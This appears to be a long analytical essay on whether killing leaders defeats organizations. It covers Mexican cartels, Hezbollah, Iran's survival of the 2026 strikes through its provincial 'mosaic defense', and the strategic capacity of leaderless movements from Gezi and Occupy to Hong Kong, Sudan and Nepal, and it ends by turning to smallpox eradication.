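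None of these studies directly compares hierarchies with networks, because it is very hard to find out how a secret group is organized. Price recorded only whether a group had one leader or several, a measure he admits is weak, and found that this made no significant difference. Johnston doubts that decentralized groups are tougher, since small cells with little contact would struggle to organize large attacks. Jordan's case studies suggest that groups that were already decentralized do withstand the loss of a leader, but she accepts that being forced to decentralize could weaken a group.

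The groups most at risk may therefore be those with one commander and no procedure for replacing him, rather than true hierarchies or true networks.

### Mexico's cartels

Price expects drug cartels to replace their leaders easily, because the money attracts a steady supply of candidates. Mexico tested this on a large scale when President Felipe Calderón's government began a campaign against the cartels in December 2006. By the time he left office six years later, his government had captured or killed 25 of the 37 men on its most-wanted list.

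*The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues, 2015) compares places where the authorities had removed a leader with a weighted mix of other places that had similar trends in violence beforehand. Killings rose after a leader's removal, both within the drug trade and among the general population. Within the drug trade, the increase came mostly in the first six months, but it lasted longer among the general population. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on the transport network.

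One reason is that a cartel may split when it loses its leader. After Mexican marines killed Arturo Beltrán Leyva in December 2009, his organization divided into two sides that fought each other, one led by his brother Héctor and the other by a senior lieutenant, Edgar Valdez Villarreal. American authorities arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, in July 2024, and by September two factions of the cartel were at war.

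Price seems to be right that cartels have plenty of people willing to lead. But cartels often lack an agreed way to choose among them, which a bureaucracy would provide. Rivals may also see a chance to take over territory. The drug trade can continue through all of this, as it did in Colombia and in the Dutch simulations of cannabis networks, so the policy's success depends on whether the aim was to break up cartels, reduce trafficking or save lives.

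### Hezbollah after September 2024

Jordan would expect Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia party and militia backed by Iran, to survive because it has a ruling council, members of parliament, schools, hospitals, a payroll and strong support among Lebanese Shia. Price's results also suggest that it would survive, because it was about forty years old in 2024. Its survival shows what a bureaucratic group can still do after losing much of its leadership, but not whether Jordan or Price is right, since both explanations fit.

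On 17 and 18 September 2024, Israel detonated thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and radios. Two days later it killed the head of the group's elite Radwan force along with other commanders, and on 27 September it killed Hassan Nasrallah, who had led Hezbollah since 1992. In early October it killed Hashem Safieddine, his expected successor. This was close to Warden's idea of parallel attack.

Hezbollah had no formal leader for about a month. In that time, fighters in southern Lebanon kept resisting an Israeli ground invasion. On 29 October the group's council chose Naim Qassem, who had been Nasrallah's deputy for three decades. On 24 November the group fired about 250 rockets and other weapons into Israel.

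A ceasefire began three days later. Nasrallah had refused to stop fighting while the war in Gaza went on, but Hezbollah dropped that condition under Qassem. By Warden's definition, Hezbollah was not paralyzed, because its new leaders could still change the group's course and get its fighters to obey, which the Apache headmen could not do for all Apaches.

Hezbollah was much weaker, though. Israel kept striking Lebanon over the following year, and Hezbollah hardly fired back. It also stayed out of Israel's twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025. Nasrallah's death can't explain all of this, because Israel had also destroyed much of the group's arsenal and killed many of its fighters. In December 2024, Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria, which cut the main overland route for Iranian weapons. Hezbollah had found a new leader in a month, but at the end of 2025 it still had no equivalent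 supply route.

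## Iran in 2026 and a state built to outlast its leaders

Seventeen months after Israel killed Nasrallah, American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader of Hezbollah's main backer, Iran. Statistical studies of leader killings mostly cover armed groups, whereas Iran is a state with ministries, an army and a formal chain of command. It had also been preparing for such an attack for about two decades.

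### The war up to December 2026

The war began on 28 February 2026. According to Gulf News' *From Khamenei to commanders*, a strike on a meeting of senior officials in Tehran killed Khamenei within the first hour. The armed forces chief, the defense minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's main military force, died the same day. Strikes in March killed the national security chief, the intelligence minister and the head of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia.

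Iran replaced them. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* describes who was in charge by November:

| Post | Holders killed | Holder in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | Ali Khamenei (28 February) | Mojtaba Khamenei |
| Revolutionary Guards commander | Hossein Salami (June 2025), Mohammad Pakpour (28 February) | Ahmad Vahidi |
| Armed forces chief | Mohammad Bagheri (June 2025), Abdolrahim Mousavi (28 February) | Ali Abdollahi |
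| National security chief | Ali Larijani (17 March) | Mohsen Rezaei |
| Basij commander | Gholamreza Soleimani (17 March) | Hossein Taeb |

A three-man council stood in for the supreme leader until 8 March, when the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new leader. According to official accounts, 59 members attended and 49 voted for Mojtaba. Azarmehr (2026) repeats these figures with some suspicion in *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again*.

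Within days of the first strikes, and before the succession was settled, Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf energy sites. It later closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The government also kept control at home. Its forces had crushed nationwide protests in January, killing thousands. Once the war began, Taeb's followers held rallies in city squares every night, which left protesters little room to gather. The authorities have executed nearly 700 people this year.

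The United States announced a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April and suspended it on 18 June, when the two governments signed a memorandum meant to lead to a permanent settlement. Anews' *Iran says reopening Hormuz 'not difficult' if US accepts Tehran's conditions* (2026) reports that American attacks resumed in early July and that Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again on 12 July. The United States reimposed the blockade the next day.

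By early December the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz was at its most intense since the summer. American officials said Iran had hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November (Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*). American aircraft were striking Iranian missile sites along the strait almost every other day, but the officials said this had not slowed the attacks on shipping.

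Mojtaba Khamenei's condition is still unknown. The strike that killed his father reportedly wounded him badly, and six months later Hafezi (2026) found in *El misterio sobre el "desfigurado" Mojtaba Khamenei* that the authorities had released no image, video or recording of him. He issued a written message on 26 November, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, but President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that it is difficult to communicate with him. Iranian officials and Western intelligence agencies agree that he is alive, but it is unclear whether he makes decisions. Six men from the Supreme National Security Council appear to make the important ones.

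### The mosaic defense

Many accounts credit Iran's survival to its "mosaic defense", a plan for provincial units to fight on without orders from the capital. Sources date it differently because it came in stages. Connell's *Iran's Military Doctrine* says the Guards announced the doctrine in 2005. Its main author was Mohammad Ali Jafari, who later became their commander. Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) dates the reorganization that put it into practice to September 2008. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* gives a date of about 2009.

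Jafari's planners worried about an American invasion. By 2003 the United States had troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, on either side of Iran, and Iranian officers had watched American forces break up the Iraqi army's command. The planners divided the Guards into 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of what were then 30 provinces. Each command has its own headquarters and chain of command, and its commander can make decisions if he loses contact with the capital.

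The plan was to use geography to wear an invader down. The regular army would meet him first, near the mountains that ring the country. As his supply lines lengthened, small cells that had stayed behind would attack them. Meanwhile, the Guards and the Basij would draw his troops into cities, where tanks and aircraft are less useful. Connell describes exercises in which they practiced ambushing armored columns.

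None of this does much against a bomber, so the doctrine's role in the 2026 war has to be shown, and the evidence is mixed. Just Security states that each of the 31 provincial commands had advance authority to launch missiles. But NESA Center's *Constrained Shield* (2026) says the Guards' Aerospace Force, a national branch, keeps Iran's ballistic missiles, and Connell discusses the missile force separately from the mosaic defense.

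The best-known evidence comes from Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, who told Al Jazeera on 1 March that military units were now independent and somewhat isolated, and were acting on general instructions they had received beforehand. He had reasons to say this whether or not it was true, because it suggested to the attackers that killing more leaders would be pointless and distanced the government from missiles that hit civilians in neighboring countries. Even if he was right, Iran could have delegated authority before the attack by sending the instructions straight to the Aerospace Force's launch crews, with little involvement from the provincial commands.

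### Why the state survived

The case for delegated command rests largely on a comparison with the twelve-day war of June 2025. Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) argues that Israel threw Iran's command into chaos by killing top commanders in the first 48 hours, and that Iran's missile fire became less coordinated over time. In 2026 Iran lost even more senior people but kept firing on several fronts. The article suggests that Iran fully implemented the doctrine only in the second war, helped by an American military build-up that gave it time to prepare.

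But the provincial commands were already well over a decade old in June 2025, so having them was not enough. Iran's targets also differed between the two wars. In 2026 it was firing at targets just across the Gulf as well as at Israel, so it could use short-range weapons that had been no help the year before.

A simpler explanation is that Iran had procedures for replacing people. Yeganeh (2026) argues in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime* that organizations such as the Guards can appoint new commanders and share out their duties. Jordan similarly argues that bureaucracy helps armed groups survive. Yeganeh also draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who holds that modern war is too complicated to run in detail from the top. Even Stalin, who disliked delegating, sent representatives to the front with authority to take command on the spot. If Pape is right, most large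 armies can keep fighting for a while without their leaders, and Iran's doctrine made less difference than its name suggests.

The weapons were also hard to reach. Iran keeps many of its missiles in tunnel complexes that it calls missile cities. *The 12 Day War Part II* (2025) judged that Israel had no weapon able to destroy the tunnels, though the launchers have to come out to fire. Israel instead hunted launchers on the surface and bombed tunnel entrances. Shuker and Milburn (2026) point out in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran's conventional navy was largely irrelevant to closing the strait. American and Israeli forces destroyed most of that navy, but Iran could still threaten merchant ships with mines, drones, missiles and small boats.

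Nobody was able to take power, either. The attackers sent no army to occupy Tehran, and the January massacres had left the opposition unable to organize. Yeganeh stresses that killing a leader does not by itself produce a coup or an uprising. A coup needs officers willing to take part, and an uprising needs a network that can take over when the government weakens.

Finally, the attackers may not have tried hard or long enough to bring the state down. Shuker and Milburn argue that American aims drifted from regime change to getting ships through the strait, and that the bombing could disrupt and punish but not force a change of government. Their account of the attackers' aims is more convincing than their mid-July conclusion that the war had ended on Iran's terms, because American attacks had already resumed by then.

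Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Timing could help separate the first two, because delegated authority matters most in the hours or days when units have no superior to ask, and replacing commanders matters more afterward. Launch logs or intercepted messages from the first days of March would show whether crews who were out of contact fired at targets chosen in advance or waited until new commanders called. They would also show whether the orders came from provincial headquarters or from the Aerospace Force. Governments rarely publish such records during a war.

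Comparing bases could show how much burying the weapons mattered. If fire from a base dropped after bombs blocked its tunnels, but not after its commander died, protecting the weapons mattered more than delegating authority. The role of a ground force is harder to test because nobody has invaded. The effect of limited aims would show up in how Iran behaved as the attacks became heavier. The United States decided in late October to respond more forcefully, and Iran's attacks on shipping continued, but the American strikes were still far from an all-out war.

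Survival also does not guarantee that a state will keep resisting. Yeganeh's counterexample is Venezuela, where Delcy Rodríguez put up only token resistance to American demands after the United States removed her predecessor, Nicolás Maduro. Both governments survived, but only Venezuela's changed its policy, so the successors' views must be part of the explanation.

### What survival has cost

Local commanders who can act alone can also start fights that their government doesn't want. Connell warned of this risk around 2010, particularly in the Gulf. On 4 March 2026 Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian ballistic missile in its border region, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of firing drones at an airport. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Missiles and drones also hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf states. Analysts who spoke to RFE/RL thought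 dispersed command might explain such strikes, but so might navigation errors, and some could have been deliberate.

Dispersed units can also have trouble acting together. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that such units would be harder to find and destroy, but less effective because they would not achieve "critical mass".

Delegating authority doesn't replace lost weapons. By July, according to Shuker and Milburn, Iran's stock had fallen from about 2,500 missiles to between 1,000 and 1,200, and its working launchers from about 480 to roughly 100. It then had about eleven missiles per launcher, up from about five at the start of the war, so by then the shortage of launchers probably limited its fire more than the shortage of missiles. In March, Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies doubted that Iran could rebuild its stocks, because many of its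 missile factories were above ground and exposed to bombing.

Some of the losses were reversible. Giustozzi's *The Iranian Armed Forces and the Third Gulf War* cites press reports from April and May that Iranians were repairing bunkers and digging out buried missiles. Recovering missiles is quicker than making new ones. By November Iran was relying heavily on drones, which are much cheaper than missiles, and American forces were shooting down about a dozen a day over the strait.

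Iran's economic output in the second quarter was 10 percent below the same period of 2025, and factories were closing because they lacked customers and spare parts. In September the blockade held oil exports to about 260,000 barrels a day, roughly a sixth of the prewar level. Pezeshkian has kept the electricity on and increased trade over land, but a long blockade could still slow the repairs the military depends on.

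Iran's leaders have also become harder to read. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London research institute, told Hindustan Times that there is now "no clear, final arbiter". The six-man council must agree on the largest decisions, and Taeb, who runs internal security, is not clearly under its control. There are reports of friction between the government and the Guards. Bucy, a former CIA analyst, accepts in *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026) that divisions exist but thinks outsiders exaggerate them. He sees a fairly coherent strategy of inflicting so much harm that the United States will not attack again.

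Bucy thinks the killings made that strategy more likely, because they removed Khamenei, who was cautious, and moved power toward military hardliners. Khamenei had refrained from disrupting trade through the strait, but his successors have kept it closed for months. In September they set seven conditions for ending the standoff, including war reparations. On 24 November, the chief negotiator ruled out talks until the United States met all seven, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran threatens to 'shift the geographical scope' of current conflict* (2026).

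Iran also showed some signs of flexibility. A proposal that Qatari diplomats delivered to the White House on 9 November would have let international nuclear inspectors return within two days of a deal, and an Iranian official suggested that Iran might give up its demand for tolls in the strait. Some obstacles to a settlement came from the United States. The Russian magazine Эксперт's *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* reports that Trump told journalists on 1 December that the United States no longer wanted a peace agreement in any form.

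### Concentrated authority and delegated functions

Iran was a hierarchy, so it is a fair test of step 2, that hierarchies concentrate important functions. On paper, few states had a more obvious center to attack, because the supreme leader had authority over the armed forces, the courts and state broadcasting, and many senior appointments needed the approval of his court of 44,000 men.

The attackers hit it on the first day, but Iran could still fire missiles, police its cities and appoint a new leader. So step 2 is too broad. A hierarchy can concentrate the right to decide while spreading out the ability to act, and it can settle in advance who takes over. An attacker needs to know which functions would stop without the people at the top, which an organization chart doesn't show.

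Some decisions still need central leadership because they can't be made in advance. Officers can draw up target lists before a war, but nobody could have decided in February what to offer Washington in November. Iran's leaders signed the June memorandum and later made a new proposal, which independent provincial commands could not have done for the country. By Warden's definition, Iran was not paralyzed, though it isn't clear whether its leaders could make every armed faction keep to a settlement.

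Iran's case is weak evidence that leaderless networks are hard to paralyze, because its resilience came largely from its central leadership. Leaders in Tehran created the provincial commands, paid for the tunnels and approved whatever instructions the units had. A network that never had a center would need another way to do these things.

Iran's supplies also remained centralized, even where its command was dispersed. Most of its oil left through southern ports, and American warships cut those exports by about five-sixths without having to find any Iranian leaders. The loss of exports had not stopped the attacks on shipping by early December. It may yet weaken Iran more than the killings did, because the Assembly of Experts could choose a new supreme leader in eight days, but Iran had no equivalent way to replace lost oil revenue.

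## Leaderless movements that survive but struggle to decide

Iran could make Washington an offer in November because it still had a government that could decide to make one. An attacker can't kill the leaders of a movement that never had any, but such a movement may also have nobody who can make or accept an offer.

Survivability is whether a group continues to exist under attack. Strategic capacity is whether it can choose a common aim, concentrate effort on it, change course and make binding agreements. The second term comes from Marshall Ganz, who organized farm workers in California before becoming a Harvard scholar. In *Resources and Resourcefulness*, he asked why the United Farm Workers succeeded in the 1960s when a rival union with more money failed. He argued in *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009) that the winning union's leaders were more motivated, had more varied contacts and skills,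 and made decisions more creatively. Ganz was mainly explaining how groups come up with good strategy, but the definition here also includes concentrating effort and keeping agreements because groups have to carry their strategy out.

The same union later lost most of its strategic capacity but survived. From 1977, its president, Cesar Chavez, purged long-serving leaders and made loyalty to himself the main test for employment. According to a biography on Ganz's website, *Marshall Ganz*, membership fell from 60,000 in the late 1970s to around 5,000. Ganz was one of the leaders who resigned, so he isn't a neutral source. A less friendly state government in the 1980s also hurt the union.

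The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka could make strategic decisions but did not survive. Their commander, Velupillai Prabhakaran, could order attacks on land and at sea and sign a ceasefire, as he did in 2002. In May 2009 the army trapped the remaining fighters on a strip of coast, killed Prabhakaran and destroyed the group as a fighting force.

### Five things a group has to coordinate

Suppose the courier firm's nine riders, who no longer have a dispatcher, want better treatment from a restaurant that pays late. They have to coordinate five things:

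- Choosing an aim. Some riders want prompt payment and others want higher rates.
- Concentrating effort. Refusing the restaurant's orders hurts more if all nine do it on a Friday night than if each picks his own evening.
- Changing tactics. The restaurant hires a student with a bicycle, and refusing orders stops working.
- Stopping. The restaurant pays what it owes, and the riders have to decide whether that is enough.
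- Making an agreement that members will keep. The restaurant offers higher rates if nobody refuses an order before summer. The offer won't last if two riders don't feel bound by it.

A leaderless group can often manage the first two, because anyone who dislikes the aim or the date can stay home. The other three come later, when people who have already joined disagree about what to do next.

### Hidden leaders and frozen tactics

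The American feminist Jo Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that a group without formal leaders gets informal ones. She was writing about women's liberation groups, many of which had rejected offices and rules. In her account, a few friends talk between meetings and arrive already agreed. The other members can't see how the decision was made, and they can't vote the friends out because they never elected them. Journalists who want a spokesperson pick one themselves.

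If she is right, a group can end up with the disadvantages of both arrangements. It has important people whom an enemy could remove, like the hidden connectors in resistance cells, but none of them has the authority to commit the others to anything.

In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes a leaderless movement that had to decide quickly. In 2013, a small protest against building over Gezi Park in Istanbul grew within days to at least hundreds of thousands of people. Only about 21 percent of the protesters had ties to a political party or nongovernmental organization. When the government invited a delegation to talks, the protesters had no recognized leaders to send, so the government chose the delegates. Its first list included television actors with no connection to the protest. After protesters ridiculed the list, the government invited activists.

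The government offered to put the park's future to a vote. Protesters discussed the offer in groups of several hundred for about nine hours, but they had no procedure for making a decision. Some started taking down their tents and others stayed. The prime minister told the protesters to leave, and a few hours later the police cleared the park.

Tufekci calls this inability to change course a "tactical freeze". She attributes it to social media, which let people gather a huge crowd without first doing the dull work that teaches them to make decisions together. The organizers of the 1955–56 bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, had to do that work. They printed 52,000 leaflets overnight and distributed them through the city's 68 African American organizations. For the next year they ran a carpool of about 325 cars. When the city changed tactics, such as by temporarily banning carpools, they had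 people who were used to meeting, raising money and settling arguments.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gezi. A federal court case helped end segregation on Montgomery's buses, so the boycotters did not win by organization alone. And the Gezi protesters saved the park, at least for a while. But Montgomery shows that a movement with known leaders can be hard to stop. The boycott continued after someone bombed Martin Luther King's house.

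Tufekci also acknowledges that having no leader can protect a movement. During the Egyptian uprising of 2011, the government invited Wael Ghonim, who had founded an important Facebook protest page, to the presidential palace. He could not have sold out the protesters in Tahrir Square even if he had wanted to, because they did not take orders from him.

### Coordinating without a head

Cathy Levine answered Freeman in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974). She thought small groups of people who trusted one another were a strength, and that formal structures would bring back the domination women had joined the movement to escape. Her argument is good on how members should treat each other, but it doesn't explain how a thousand small groups would respond to an offer.

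The defenders' strongest reply is that people can coordinate without a leader in several ways, including through common signals and shared norms. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without communicating. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone picked noon. Protesters can similarly converge on a well-known square or an anniversary. Shared norms also help, since no one has to order protesters not to loot if everyone already accepts that they shouldn't.

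Groups can also federate. Each local assembly sends a delegate to a council with instructions, and can recall the delegate for ignoring them. With 50 members in each assembly and 50 delegates in each council, three layers cover 125,000 people. If each layer needs two days to meet, the assemblies can consider an offer and return an answer in six days. Any amendment starts the process again. A federation can therefore make binding agreements, but only slowly, and an opponent can set a deadline it can't meet, such as five days.

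Jo Freeman would not have objected to any of this. She wanted groups to assign specific jobs to specific people democratically, hold those people responsible, and rotate the jobs. So she and the federalists agree on more than their slogans suggest, and they disagree mainly with people who want no formal structure.

### Occupy and Hong Kong

Occupy Wall Street began on 17 September 2011 with a march of about a thousand people in New York, some of whom camped in Zuccotti Park. Within a month people had demonstrated in more than 900 cities. Adbusters, the Canadian magazine that proposed the occupation, had asked the occupiers to choose one demand, but they never did. The camp's general assembly sought consensus and, failing that, required a 90 percent vote, so a little over a tenth of those present could block any proposal.

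Police cleared the park on 15 November. The slogan about the 99 percent lasted, and it probably changed how American politicians talked about inequality. They could adopt it without conceding anything because the movement had no agreed demands. Some occupiers preferred to make none because they thought demands would legitimize the institutions they opposed, so Occupy's failure at the first task was partly deliberate.

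Hong Kong's protesters did much better in 2019, when they opposed a bill allowing extradition to mainland China. On 16 June, nearly two million people marched, according to the organizers, or 338,000 according to the police. A coalition of established groups organized the largest marches. Protesters coordinated most other actions through online forums, where users voted suggestions up or down, and through shared norms. One norm, "be water", meant gathering, leaving before the police could surround the crowd, and gathering again elsewhere. Another was that peaceful and militant protesters should not denounce each other.

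The 2019 Hong Kong protesters moved from marches to occupying the airport, forming human chains and besieging police stations. These repeated changes are hard to reconcile with a tactical freeze. After a crowd at the airport tied up two men from the mainland on 13 August, other protesters apologized the next day. In November, pro-democracy candidates won more than 380 of the 452 elected seats on the district councils.

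The movement had difficulty stopping. The government suspended the bill in June and promised in September to withdraw it, but by then the protesters had five demands and a slogan, "not one less", and nobody had the authority to settle for three. The norm against denouncing other protesters held the movement together but made the militants hard to restrain. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, and mass protest ended. By then the police had arrested thousands of people, few of whom were leaders in any ordinary sense.

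A leader probably could not have won the Hong Kong protesters a better deal, because Beijing never seemed willing to allow the free elections that were among their five demands. The protests are better evidence that a leaderless crowd can adapt than that a leader would have saved the movement. They also count against the idea that leaderless movements are safe, since the authorities controlled the whole city and could arrest people anywhere in it.

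### Sudan's resistance committees

Sudan is the best test of federated councils. Neighborhood resistance committees became a main force in the protests that began in December 2018, alongside an association of professional unions. In April 2019 the army removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for thirty years. On 3 June security forces killed more than a hundred people at a sit-in outside army headquarters, and the new military rulers cut off the internet. Because the committees did not depend on a website, they could still spread the word by leaflet and by knocking on doors, and on 30 June hundreds of thousands of people marched.

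A coalition of parties and unions signed the agreement that followed in August, but the committees did not. The coalition shared power with the generals until the generals took full control in a coup in October 2021. The committees then organized protests for more than a year under the slogan "no negotiation, no partnership, no legitimacy". Committees in Khartoum published a draft plan for civilian government four months after the coup, and agreed on a joint version with committees in other states later that year.

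The councils took months to choose an aim and put it in writing, which Occupy never managed, but they could not make the generals accept it. In April 2023 the army and a rival paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, went to war. Many committee members turned to running "emergency response rooms", which organize communal kitchens, clinics and evacuations. These rooms save lives and have survived a war that destroyed much of the state, but they have had little influence over when the war ends. A federation that decided faster might not have had more influence, because it would still have faced two armies without one of its own.

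### Removing a ruler and choosing the next one

People in a crowd can agree that a ruler must go even if they agree on nothing else. Someone then has to choose his successor from many options within days.

| Country | From first protests to the ruler's fall | Who took over |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | 18 days | A military council |
| Sudan, 2018–19 | Nearly 4 months | A military council, later joined by civilians |
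| Nepal, 2025 | 2 days | A former chief justice, as interim prime minister |
| Madagascar, 2025 | 20 days | An army colonel |

Protesters in Egypt had united around the demand that President Hosni Mubarak resign. Tufekci reports that when the military announced that he had gone and that it was taking over, the protesters in Tahrir Square had no way to deliberate or negotiate. They could only stay or leave, and most left. The political scientist Peter Krause adds in Manara Magazine's *The Dilemma for Rebel Leaders* (2020) that the gains went to the country's two strongest organizations, the Muslim Brotherhood and the army.

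Nepal's protesters came closest to choosing a government. On 8 September 2025, after the government blocked most large social media platforms, police killed 19 people at youth protests against the ban and corruption. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds burned the parliament building. Protesters then debated his replacement on a Discord chat server with over 100,000 members. Fewer than 8,000 people voted in the final poll, and about half of them chose Sushila Karki, a retired chief justice. She took office on 12 September, after talks involving the president, the army chief and protest representatives.

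The poll gave everyone a name they could quickly agree on. It worked partly because Karki would govern only until an election in March 2026, so people who wanted different things could all accept her. Voters and parties made the long-term choice in that election, which a party founded in 2022 won. Its candidate, the former Kathmandu mayor Balendra Shah, became prime minister.

Madagascar's protests began on 25 September 2025 over power and water cuts. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protests continued, and the United Nations counted at least 22 deaths. On 11 October an elite army unit sided with the protesters. Three days later one of its officers, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, took power, promising elections within two years. When he named a prime minister the following week, the youth movement complained that he hadn't consulted it. The young protesters had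 made the country ungovernable for Rajoelina, but they lacked the colonel's soldiers and chain of command.

In Morocco, a Discord group called GenZ 212 started protests on 27 September 2025 for better hospitals and schools, and grew to well over 100,000 members. Its members voted on whether to demonstrate, and in October they paused the protests for a speech by the king, the kind of orderly stop Hong Kong's protesters couldn't arrange. Fewer people came when the protests resumed. The government stayed in power that autumn under the prime minister whose dismissal they had demanded, though it announced a large increase in health and education spending. Nobody signed an agreement on the protesters' behalf, so the government could decide how much of the increase to deliver.

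### Leaderless resistance

In the 1980s and 1990s, some violent extremists on the American far right promoted a doctrine of "leaderless resistance", in which individuals and tiny cells act without orders so that an informer can betray very few people. The scholar Jeffrey Kaplan, who studied the doctrine in the 1990s, saw it as a sign of weakness, adopted by people who had given up hope of a mass following.

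Paul Joosse found that having no leader helped the Earth Liberation Front, whose members committed arson in the name of the environment. People with very different politics could act under one name because they never had to agree on anything beyond the cause. For the same reason, they had no way to turn separate attacks into a campaign with shared demands. Leaderless cells can do terrible harm and keep reappearing for decades, but they have come nowhere near overthrowing a government.

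Loose networks also have trouble restraining their members. Adam Elkus's *Can Strategy Be Crowdsourced?*, published by OODA Loop, gives the example of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq. Al-Qaeda's leaders wrote to him that his massacres of civilians were damaging their cause. He had his own network and didn't need theirs, so he carried on.

### Do united armed movements win more often?

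Krause, in *The Structure of Success*, found that alliances between factions make little difference to an armed movement's success, though supporters usually urge factions to unite. He compared 17 campaigns by 16 groups in the Palestinian and Algerian national movements, and sorted them by the number of significant groups, meaning the strongest group and any other at least a third as large. Campaigns did best when a movement had only one significant group. Allied groups did little better than openly divided ones, because each still worried about which of them would rule afterward.

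In *Rebel Power*, he extended the work to the Irish and Zionist movements, for a total of 44 campaigns, and again found that movements with one dominant group were the most likely to win a state.

Algeria shows how dominance helps with the later tasks on the list. By 1958 the National Liberation Front, or FLN, had destroyed or absorbed its Algerian rivals. After losing the Battle of Algiers in 1957, it could move the fighting to the countryside without a rival exploiting the defeat. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, looked for a more moderate Algerian group to negotiate with but couldn't find one. When French settlers opposed to independence killed Muslim civilians in 1962 to wreck the peace talks, the FLN held back its own retaliation for months. If the movement had contained several strong groups, at least one would probably have struck back at once.

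Kathleen Cunningham, by contrast, found that governments are more likely to make concessions to divided movements. Krause suggests that both findings could be right if governments buy off parts of a divided movement with small concessions and make large ones only when a single group can guarantee the peace. He also admits, in the comments below *Power, Violence, and the Outcomes of National and Insurgent Movements* (2014), that the Afghan insurgents who fought the Soviet Union succeeded despite being divided.

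The reviewers in McAllister, Bakke and colleagues' *Roundtable 10-16* (2018) mostly admired Krause's book, but three of them thought he paid too little attention to the opponent. Adria Lawrence doubted that the Palestinians would have a state today even if one group had always dominated their movement. Krause's sample of four national movements is also small, and he counted organizations without testing how each one made decisions. His work is therefore evidence against having many rival groups, but weaker evidence about a single group run by councils.

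Having one dominant group also has drawbacks. The FLN became dominant largely by killing other Algerians, and it has dominated Algeria's politics since independence. Krause thinks this is typical, because a movement with one strong group is the most likely to win but the least likely to produce a democracy.

### Softening the trade-off

Scattering a movement's organizers makes it safer but slows its decisions, as it does for resistance cells. Groups differ considerably in how much strategic capacity they lose for a given gain in safety.

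The FLN gave up rather little of its ability to make decisions. In October 1956 French forces intercepted an airliner and captured several of its best-known leaders, including Ahmed Ben Bella. The FLN had a collective leadership and other people to take over, so the war continued. Less than six years later, it could still sign a ceasefire and enforce it on most of its fighters.

Deciding some things in advance also helps. Iran gave its military units instructions before they lost contact with their commanders. Protesters can similarly agree on the first day which concessions would be enough and how they will vote on an offer. With such an agreement, the Gezi protesters would still have argued about the plebiscite, but they would have known when they had reached a decision.

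A movement can also appoint negotiators for a single set of talks, with written limits and a vote on the result. If the authorities arrest them, it appoints others. Ganz recommends a "snowflake", in which small teams of leaders train further leaders, who form their own teams. He developed it for Barack Obama's 2007–08 presidential campaign, according to Tom LoBianco, and described it as neither top-down nor strictly bottom-up. It helped volunteers organize, but they didn't face arrest, and Obama's headquarters still set the strategy.

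Sometimes a movement can do without most of this because survival is enough. That happens when the opponent has somewhere to withdraw to, keeps suffering losses while it stays, and can leave without the movement's consent. Each unit then only has to keep inflicting losses. The Afghan insurgents fought the Soviet Union under these conditions, with weapons and money from abroad. Afghanistan's government, Pakistan, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1988 accords on the Soviet withdrawal without them, and the last Soviet troops left in February 1989. The insurgents still had to decide who would rule. After the government in Kabul fell in 1992, they fought one another for the capital and destroyed much of it.

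## Disease eradication and why smallpox ended

Leaderless movements survive partly because governments rarely find every member. Public-health campaigns have tried to do the equivalent with several diseases and succeeded with two. Smallpox had no leader or hub whose loss would have ended it, since almost any patient could start a new outbreak. In 1967 it infected at least ten million people in more than thirty countries, but ten years later nobody was catching it.

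Eradication means reducing a population to zero, while control means holding it at a low level. Besides smallpox, the only disease that has been eradicated is rinderpest, which killed cattle. Campaigns against malaria, polio and Guinea worm have greatly reduced cases but have never reached zero.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads with the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. If R0 is 5, one case leads to 5, then 25, then 125. If 60 percent of people are already immune, only two of those five can catch the disease, so the outbreak still grows. At 80 percent, each case leads to just one more, and above that the outbreak shrinks. In general,

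immunity needed = 1 − 1 ÷ R0

For R0 = 5, this is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. Measles, with an R0 of about 15, needs about 93 percent.

This is the formula for the critical loss of a random network, with R0 in place of κ − 1. An immune person is in effect a deleted node, and the disease dies out once the remaining network no longer has a giant component. Keeping transmission below one new infection per case has the same effect as keeping removal above regrowth in the population equation.

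The formula assumes that immunity is spread evenly. Suppose 80 percent of a country is immune, with 95 percent immune in the cities and 65 percent in an equally populous countryside. If the two populations rarely mix, each rural case still leads to 5 × 0.35, or 1.75, new ones, so the disease keeps spreading in the villages even though the national average looks adequate.

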